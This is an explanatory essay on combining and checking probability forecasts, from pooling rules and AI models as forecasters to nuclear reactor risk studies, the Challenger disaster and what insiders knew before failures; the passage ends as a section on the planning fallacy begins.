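The mean forecast, 13.2 percent, is correct if the forecasters hold competing accounts of the world and each account is equally likely to be the right one. But 10 of the 13.2 points come from the person who said 50 percent, who may have meant only that she had no idea.

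Using the median means assuming that the middle forecast is a fair guide and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are. This limits the influence of wild answers, but also that of a single well-informed forecaster.

The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as an amount of evidence, so a move from 1 to 0.1 percent counts for about as much as a move from 50 to 9 percent, because both divide the odds by about ten. Using this rule assumes that people can tell one in a thousand from one in a million, since a single very low answer greatly lowers the result and a single zero makes it zero.

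For an event that would cost $1 billion, the three rules give expected losses ranging from $35 million to $132 million, even though the forecasters' beliefs are the same.

### Extremising

The Good Judgment Project's most successful formula took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raised it to a power. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the formula also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had made more effort. It outperformed the alternatives in all four years.

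Raising the odds to a power greater than 1 moves the forecast away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremising. For example, if the pooled forecast is 70 percent, the odds are 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent.

Suppose two people both start at 50 percent, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who saw both would multiply by 7/3 twice and arrive at 84 percent. The average of the two forecasts is only 70 percent, but extremising that average by squaring its odds gives 84 percent. If both people had read the same report instead, 70 percent would be right, and extremising would count the report twice.

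The starting point also matters, because the usual formula works only if 50 percent is a sensible place to start. Suppose everyone knows that such events happen 10 percent of the time, and two people with separate evidence each say 30 percent. Each person's evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice gives about 62 percent. Squaring the odds of 30 percent instead gives about 16 percent, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

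The project did not have to guess how much information its forecasters shared, because it could estimate the power from hundreds of resolved questions. An organiser without such a record has no good way to choose the power, and the choice matters a great deal for unlikely events. For example, squaring the odds of the 3.5 percent forecast above lowers it to 0.13 percent.

### The surprisingly popular answer

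Sometimes the people who know the answer are in the minority and have no track record to identify them. For such cases, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, ask people for both their own answer and the share of others they expect to give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 65 percent say yes, but people predict on average that 75 percent will. "No" then gets 35 percent, more than the predicted 25 percent, so the method correctly picks "no".

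Prelec and his co-authors tested the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted, on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The method depends on a minority who know both the truth and why others will miss it. Such a minority exists for state capitals but may not for a question about the distant future. An answer could then be surprisingly popular only because a close-knit minority underestimates how many people agree with it.

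### AI systems as forecasters

AI language models can now answer the same questions as human panels, at very little cost. Tests on past events can overstate their accuracy, because the outcomes may be in their training data. ForecastBench, a test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models were already more accurate than the median forecast from members of the public, and would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if the trend continued. Models released since then are much stronger at many other tasks and may well match superforecasters already.

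Adding a model's forecasts to a human crowd's can improve accuracy even if the model is no more accurate than the crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared the median of twelve models with a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference, though 31 questions are too few to reliably detect a small one. In a second experiment, they showed two models the human median. The models' forecasts improved by 17 to 28 percent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts did better, because a model that has seen the human median no longer makes errors independent of the crowd's.

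The twelve models also gave "yes" a probability above 50 percent on average, although the outcomes split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. Those were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to forecasting.

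If the errors of ten models had a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts would be about as accurate as the average of 1.2 models with independent errors. Averaging one model with an equally accurate human crowd would cut the expected squared error by 25 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and by 5 percent at 0.9. The correlation between model and crowd errors is likely to rise as more models look up market prices and published forecasts, and as more people consult models before answering.

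## Can forecasts of rare or unprecedented events be checked?

Forecasting tournaments had hundreds of resolved questions, which let organisers identify the best forecasters and tune the formulas for combining forecasts. Rare events provide very little evidence of this kind.

Suppose one forecaster says that a certain accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and another says 0.1 percent. A year without an accident has a probability of 0.99 if the 1 percent forecast is right and 0.999 if the 0.1 percent forecast is right. If years are independent, n quiet years favour the lower forecast by

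(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ to 1.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, n must be ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99), or about 331. Fifty quiet years give odds of only 1.6 to 1. The numbers grow quickly as the probabilities shrink:

| Forecasts compared | Trials without an event needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 31 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 331 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | about 3,300 |
| 0.01% and 0.001% | about 33,000 |

A single accident would count for much more, favouring the 1 percent forecast by 10 to 1.

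Many trials can take place in the same year. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so 331 reactor-years pass in less than a calendar year. But a one-off event, such as a particular war, provides only one trial. If it doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent differ by about 0.0001, roughly the same as the difference between forecasts of 60 percent and 60.01 percent for an event that does happen.

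Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored if it happens, because nobody would be left to score them. If humanity survives, a forecaster who stated a probability q gets a squared error of q², so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. Some forecasters have joked about answering this way, according to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

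### How the question moves the answer

If an estimate of a small probability can't be checked against outcomes, it should at least stay the same when the question is reworded, but such estimates often change.

The most extreme example comes from a public survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The survey was connected with the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters in 2022 about threats to humanity. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. When a follow-up asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

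With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

The follow-up changed the format and also showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. These examples may have lowered the answers. A percentage scale may also distort answers, by raising them, because people who think in whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying zero. Specialists who already had a number in mind would probably be less affected, but we can't tell from the experiment how much less.

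Readers may also mistake 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). The paper recommends giving the same probability in several formats. A survey could show each respondent her answer in another format, such as "5 in every 100", and let her correct it.

Asking people about a rare event can change how likely they think it is. The post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it far too much weight once someone makes them think about the event.

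Naming an event's possible causes tends to raise the probability people assign to it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students what share of deaths in the United States result from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent.

A 2022 survey of AI researchers produced a similar oddity. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent, but the median for the same outcome through a failure to control AI was 10 percent, even though such a failure is only one way the outcome could happen. Different respondents answered the two questions, and because many chose round numbers, a few people can move a median from 5 to 10. The answers also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential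 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when a 2023 survey repeated the broader question, the median was again 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent.

Forecasts of when an event will happen can depend on how the question is worded. Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, asked some people for their chance of living to a given age and others for their chance of dying by it. The answers about living implied a life expectancy seven to nine years longer than the answers about dying did.

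Researchers can also ask for the year by which an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened, but this question works poorly for rare events. Someone who believes the yearly risk is a constant 0.1 percent should name a year 693 years away, while someone who believes it is 0.2 percent should name one 346 years away. If asked for the probability within ten years, they should answer about 1 and 2 percent. People who think the event will probably never happen have no year to give. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will have experiences, asked some respondents for probabilities by given dates and others for dates at given probabilities, so analysts can compare the two kinds of answer.

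### Nearer events as stand-ins

A common proposal is to score people on related events that resolve sooner, then trust the distant forecasts of those who did well. The tournament also included short-run questions, so its organisers could try this. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy did not help in choosing between the high estimates and the low ones. Many of the short-run questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favours people who habitually give low probabilities.

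A nearer event can still be evidence about a distant one if it is much more likely on the way to disaster than otherwise. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, she should raise her estimate to

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent,

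and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 1.6 percent. With chances of 50 and 40 percent instead of 90 and 30, her estimate would move only to 12.2 or 8.5 percent.

Good warning signs are hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock complain of "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The 90 and the 30 are also forecasts that nobody has checked. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to have people who disagree settle in advance which near-term events would change their minds. This stops them from reinterpreting a sign after it appears, but if they disagree about what it means, they can both be consistent and still end up no closer to agreement.

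### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. It works well if data exist for the separate steps but not for the disaster itself.

Multiplying probability estimates compounds small errors in them. If a disaster needs six steps and each has a 50 percent chance, its probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. A forecaster who puts every step at 60 percent gets 4.7 percent, and one who puts every step at 40 percent gets 0.4 percent. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so if each of six estimates is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If all six are too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 64.

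Forecasters can also easily underestimate the probability of an event by treating the steps that lead to it as independent. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails 1 percent of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each generator's failures comes from a flood that stops both, both fail about 1 time in 900.

Forecasts of disaster can also give too little weight to causes that nobody listed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 percent of cases to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 percent to cover the missing causes, but it was only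 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

### The reactor estimates and what happened next

Nuclear engineers have used this method for half a century, long enough to compare some of their estimates with experience. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

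The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, using industrial records where they existed and expert judgment where they didn't. It never asked anyone to guess the probability of a meltdown. For each failure, it gave a range meant to contain the true rate with 90 percent probability. For example, it estimated that a pump would fail to start 1 time in 1,000, with a range from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

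For parts that might fail together, the team often estimated the chance of a joint failure as the geometric mean of two extremes: the probability if the failures were independent and the probability if they always happened together. For two pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000, those extremes are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so the estimate was about 1 in 32,000. No data supported the choice of this midpoint.

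The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether such figures were too high or too low, but judged that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

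US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, and the study's estimate implies about a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown in that time. They have since run for about 4,700 more reactor-years without another meltdown. Over the whole period, the estimate implies an expected total of about 0.26 meltdowns and a 23 percent chance of at least one. The American record is therefore quite compatible with the estimate, but also with a rate several times higher.

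The worldwide record is worse. The study's figure implies one melted core in about 20,000 reactor-years, but five have melted in the best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the five meltdowns were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 0.4 percent. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident leaves three, and the chance of at least three when one is expected is 8 percent. The study had also examined only two plants, both American, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

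The failure rates that make up the estimate can be tested more strictly, because those failures happen much more often than meltdowns. Roger Cooke, who developed the classical model for weighting experts, compared several of the study's failure rates with operating experience. All of the observed rates fell outside the study's 90 percent ranges, which supports Lewis's criticism far more strongly than the few meltdowns do.

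Engineers also learned from near misses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed incidents at US plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated how close each had come to severe core damage. Its 1982 analysis implied a rate of between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 reactor-years for such damage, though Three Mile Island itself accounts for much of that, and the industry argued that the rate was far too high. Even the lower rate would imply about eight more cases in the 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. None occurred, partly because regulators and operators changed the plants and the training, and once people act on a warning, later experience no longer tests the original forecast.

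The study did help engineers identify the main sources of risk. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the later accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that operators misread.

The commission collected expert judgments more carefully in its next big study, finished in 1990. Experts received background papers on each question and training in probability, prepared their own analyses and discussed them with the rest of a panel. Each then gave a probability distribution in a private interview, and the team averaged the distributions with equal weights. For accidents that start inside the plant, the estimates for five plants ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, so a single figure for all reactors had hidden large differences between plants.

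Jackson and colleagues take the 1975 study as inspiration for modelling AI risks. One method they describe, which Malcolm Murray and co-authors proposed in 2025, splits a scenario such as a cyberattack into how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. Experts, or language models used in their place, estimate how much AI changes each number, and a computer simulation combines the estimates.

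The method still has the old problems. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume the parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for this takes a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations. Participants in their workshop of 22 experts suggested that many estimates are lower bounds, because the models cover only some scenarios.

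The biggest difference from reactors is that pumps fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, while most steps towards an AI catastrophe have no comparable record. Jackson and colleagues propose testing individual steps by experiment, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task. Such experiments could correct the estimate for one step without validating the overall forecast.

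### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. Policymakers might ask for two, one assuming a policy is adopted and one assuming it isn't, and treat the difference as the policy's effect. That inference can be badly wrong, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains with the example of mask mandates.

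Suppose a severe and a mild outbreak are equally likely. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case, from 500,000 to 400,000 or from 100,000 to 80,000. Governments impose one in 80 percent of severe outbreaks and 20 percent of mild ones. An excellent forecaster will then expect

0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 80,000 = 336,000 deaths with a mandate, and
0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000 without one.

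Someone who reads the difference as an effect will conclude that masks kill 156,000 people.

Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same. But nobody can observe the same country both with and without a policy, so the answers can't be scored. Ordinary conditional forecasts can be scored only if their conditions come true, so for conditions that each have a 5 percent chance, about 95 percent of the forecasts will never be scored.

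### Scoring people against each other

When outcomes are unavailable, an organiser can score people's answers against other people's answers instead. Drazen Prelec, who later helped to devise the "surprisingly popular" method, proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest is

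ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ share that people predicted).

If 30 percent of people say that a risk is above 1 percent, and people had predicted that 20 percent would, those who said so score ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41. Those who disagreed score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −0.13. Honesty raises a person's expected score because anyone who holds an opinion should take that as evidence that it is fairly common, and so expect it to be more common than others predict. The proof assumes that respondents reason this way from the same starting beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite work by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

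An honest answer can still be wrong, and the formula does not use the event's outcome. Members of a close-knit group who share a mistaken belief will score well if outsiders underestimate how common that belief is. They can also agree on an answer beforehand.

Peer prediction pays a person according to how well her answer predicts somebody else's. In its simplest version, two people earn more the closer their answers are. They can collect the full reward by both answering zero, without thinking about the question.

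In reciprocal scoring, the organiser tries to prevent this by choosing the other people carefully. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They might all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects careful people to reach the same answer, the only sensible choice for the others is to do that work too.

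The difficulty comes when a forecaster expects careful people to be wrong. In the authors' mathematical model, she cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. If she believes the probability is T and expects the others to say M, her best report is

(αT + πM) ÷ (α + π).

With α = 1, π = 3, T = 10 percent and M = 2 percent, she reports 4 percent. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that T and M are the same on average. This assumption excludes shared bias, the error one would most like to detect.

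Private information raises a similar problem. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 opponents has a 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, however, the chance that all of them miss it is 95 percent. Someone who does find it must also persuade her teammates before their median moves.

In their first experiment, in June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month, so the forecasts could be checked against outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes for accuracy, compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or enter a lottery. People rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second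 measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding people for matching the panel (reciprocal scoring) did slightly worse than rewarding them for accuracy. The experiment shows that asking people to predict good forecasters' answers works when those answers are close to the truth, as one would expect for forecasts a few weeks ahead.

The second experiment came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they drew on the same kinds of published models and news. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual total was about 379,000. For 2021 it was about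 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Both teams also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order highly, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders compared with other policies.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15 percent. That is small next to the errors in the death forecasts, so most of the error probably came from what the forecasters actually believed.

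The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the tournament on existential risk, the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They would have earned the same scores even if the views they predicted were all wrong, though they may well be better judges of the risks too.

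## Do insiders foresee their own organisation's failures?

The two teams of forecasters who ranked Covid policies had probably read much the same published models and news. People inside an organisation also know unpublished facts, such as that an order fell through or a part keeps cracking. Their pay and reputation depend on how the organisation does, which gives them a reason to think hard about its future but sometimes also to keep quiet about what they expect.

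When an organisation fails without warning, there are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Evidence one would expect to find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders did not know | Their private choices were as confident as their public statements | Outside evidence, such as how similar ventures turned out |
| They knew and did not say | Their private choices or anonymous answers were gloomier than their public statements | Anonymity, protection from punishment, pay for accuracy |
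| They said so and nobody acted | Memos, objections or estimates that managers overruled or never saw | A route that takes warnings to people who can act on them |

### Sales forecasts inside companies

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 small prediction markets that Hewlett-Packard ran among its staff between 1996 and 1999. In most of them, staff bet on how much of a product the company would sell in a month about three months away. The organisers divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten ranges, with a separate contract for each. Each market had 7 to 26 traders, mostly from marketing and finance. They traded under ID numbers, using cash and contracts the organisers gave them.

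Hewlett-Packard also made official forecasts for eight of the 12 outcomes.

| Product | Actual sales | Official forecast | Market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 249 | 230 |
| B | 1,152 | 1,838 | 1,794 |
| C | 1,840 | 1,681 | 1,690 |
| D | 2,210 | 1,501 | 1,512 |
| B, later month | 128 | 90 | 97 |
| C, later month | 2,002 | 2,084 | 1,861 |
| D, later month | 1,788 | 1,786 | 1,746 |
| E | 166 | 119 | 125 |

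The market was more accurate than the official forecast in six of the eight cases. On average it missed by 19.8 percent of actual sales, compared with 22.0 percent for the official forecast. When the official forecast was badly wrong, the market was usually wrong in the same direction and by nearly as much.

Hewlett-Packard's staff had a reason to hide what they knew, because the company also used the official forecast to set sales quotas and pay. A sales manager who expected a good quarter gained by forecasting a poor one. If this incentive had caused most of the official forecast's error, a prediction market that rewarded accuracy should have been much more accurate. It was only slightly more accurate, so most of the error probably came from things that nobody in the company knew. However, the official forecasters sometimes used the market's results, which may have narrowed the gap.

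Later corporate markets had similar, modest success. At the chipmaker Intel, a related betting system beat the official sales forecast 59 percent of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that markets at Google, Ford and a third firm had a mean squared error up to 25 percent lower than that of the companies' own experts, which makes a typical error up to about 13 percent smaller.

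*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who traded in prediction markets were too optimistic about their company. New employees tended to take the optimistic side, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so the market contained fewer independent opinions than traders.

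The biases shrank over time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced traders and those with good records bet against the biases, while less skilled traders dropped out. But people can learn this way only if they see many outcomes. Employees may see dozens of sales forecasts resolve in a few years, but few see their company fail even once.

Companies have been slow to use these markets in their decisions, despite the gains in accuracy. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the markets' record at Google and many other companies as mixed.

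### Anonymous ratings of a company's outlook

On Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously, reviewers can say how they expect the business to do over the next six months. In *What Do Employees Know?*, Huang, Li and Markov (2018) found that the average of these forecasts helped to predict a company's later operating performance, even after controlling for its past accounts. The average was more informative when it came from a larger and more diverse group of employees.

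An earlier version of *What Do Employees Know?* reports that the ratings predicted bad news better than good news, which suggests that many employees foresee trouble and will say so when they can do it anonymously. Huang, Li and Markov suggest that employees have more reason to look for bad news, presumably because it threatens their jobs.

The people who post reviews are not a random sample of staff, and some may be unhappy or about to leave. If they are always equally pessimistic, an analyst can still learn from a change in a company's rating. But a rating of "better" or "worse" does not give the probability of a particular failure.

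These ratings could also help a company's own managers. *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees* compares employees' ratings with managers' earnings forecasts, and argues that information is spread widely through a modern firm but is hard for managers to collect. Some employees have reasons to withhold it, and some of it is lost as it is passed up to managers.

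### Safety surveys and injuries

Safety researchers usually ask workers to describe their workplace, not to forecast accidents. A safety climate survey might ask whether managers would stop an unsafe job even if that meant missing a deadline. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined the results of studies that compared such answers with injury counts.

Many of those studies compared workers' answers with injuries that had already happened. They can't show that workers foresaw anything, because someone who has just watched a colleague break an arm will probably rate safety lower. Beus and colleagues therefore separated them from studies that counted injuries after the survey. Work groups or sites with better average ratings tended to have fewer injuries in both kinds of study. The correlation was −0.24 with later injuries, across 11 samples, and −0.29 with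 earlier injuries, across 10.

The difference between −0.24 and −0.29 could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke, from 2006, found the opposite order, with −0.33 in prospective studies and −0.22 in retrospective ones. However, she did not separate individuals' answers from group averages.

A correlation of −0.24 is useful but weak. If ratings and injury rates both followed a bell curve, the group with the better rating would have the lower injury rate in about 58 percent of randomly chosen pairs. The correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The correlation also doesn't show whether the survey adds anything to last year's injury count, which a safety manager already has.

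Group averages were more informative than individual answers. In the retrospective studies, individual ratings correlated at only −0.16 with injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) also found a stronger link for groups than for individuals.

Workers often know about injuries but don't report them. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. If workers hide injuries most often where managers care least about safety, the records make those workplaces look safer than they are, and the surveys predict actual injuries better than their correlation with recorded injuries suggests.

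### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000.

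Managers took the 24 earlier flights, which had all returned safely, as evidence that the shuttle was safe. But even at the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. That record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

The near misses should have worried NASA officials more. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. It had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which such a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion and that nobody understood why the damage varied, so it could easily be worse next time.

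Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, wrote to his managers in July 1985 that a failure of the seals could cost lives. The evening before the launch, he and other engineers there advised against flying in the cold weather forecast for the next day. Their managers supported them at first but reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. An anonymous survey would have added little, since the engineers had already objected openly.

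The managers' own figure is harder to explain. Feynman suggests that they may have knowingly exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because poor communication kept them from learning what their engineers knew.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) recounts that NASA had also long distrusted risk estimates. An early analysis for the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5 percent, and the agency's head stopped the risk analysis because he thought such numbers could do great harm. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon then succeeded, which made it easy to dismiss the method.

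The engineers did not agree with each other, either. For a failure of the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected these estimates:

| Source | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated a much lower risk from the shuttle's main engines than the other engineers did. They had a stake in the answer, but they also knew the engines best, and we can't tell from the flight record who was right. No main engine caused the loss of a shuttle in the programme's 135 flights, but there would have been a 26 percent chance of that even if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight.

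For the shuttle as a whole, the engineers' estimates clearly fit the record better. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. A risk of 1 in 100 per flight would give 1.35 expected losses, while at 1 in 100,000 the chance of losing two or more would be about one in a million.

But even 1 in 100 may have been far too low for the early flights. NASA later recalculated the risk using what it had learned over 30 years. The space history website collectSPACE reported the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. Orr (2015), who worked on the shuttle's software, cites 1 in 12 from NASA's analysis. If the reported risks are right, the chance of 24 safe flights before the accident was only about 7 percent.

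The analysts were working in hindsight and knew what had caused both accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and fell greatly only after the accidents revealed those causes. The engineers were right to warn about the seals, but they probably did not know how dangerous the shuttle was as a whole.

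### Bankers' own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. US house prices then collapsed, and many people concluded that the bankers must have known it was coming. The official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". One test of whether the bankers knew is what they did with their own money.

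Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, took the names of middle managers who worked with these securities from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They then used public records to trace the houses these managers had bought and sold. They did the same for two comparison groups, lawyers who did not specialise in property and financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses, so extra income alone should not explain a difference between them and the managers.

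If the managers had expected a crash, they might have sold houses before prices fell. But moving is expensive and nobody can time a crash exactly, so Cheng and his co-authors also looked for a weaker sign of worry, which was whether managers had avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive houses between 2004 and 2006.

They did neither, and on average they increased their exposure to the housing market during the boom. Their homes did significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170 percent from 2000 and then fell by more than 40 percent. Managers whose firms did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own homes.

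This is strong evidence that most of these managers did not know. They had a strong reason to protect their savings, and they could buy a house without telling an employer or the public what they believed. However, they could have hedged their losses in ways the public records don't show, for example by betting against housebuilders' shares. The study also covers middle managers, not chief executives, and their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about loans to poorer borrowers.

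Some managers may have known that many of the loans were bad without foreseeing a nationwide fall in house prices. E-mails disclosed in later lawsuits show bank staff calling some of the securities garbage. Insiders can know a product's faults well and still misjudge how much damage they will do. Outsiders may judge that better. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cheng and colleagues found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did.

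### Why insiders' plans run late

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work took longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979.

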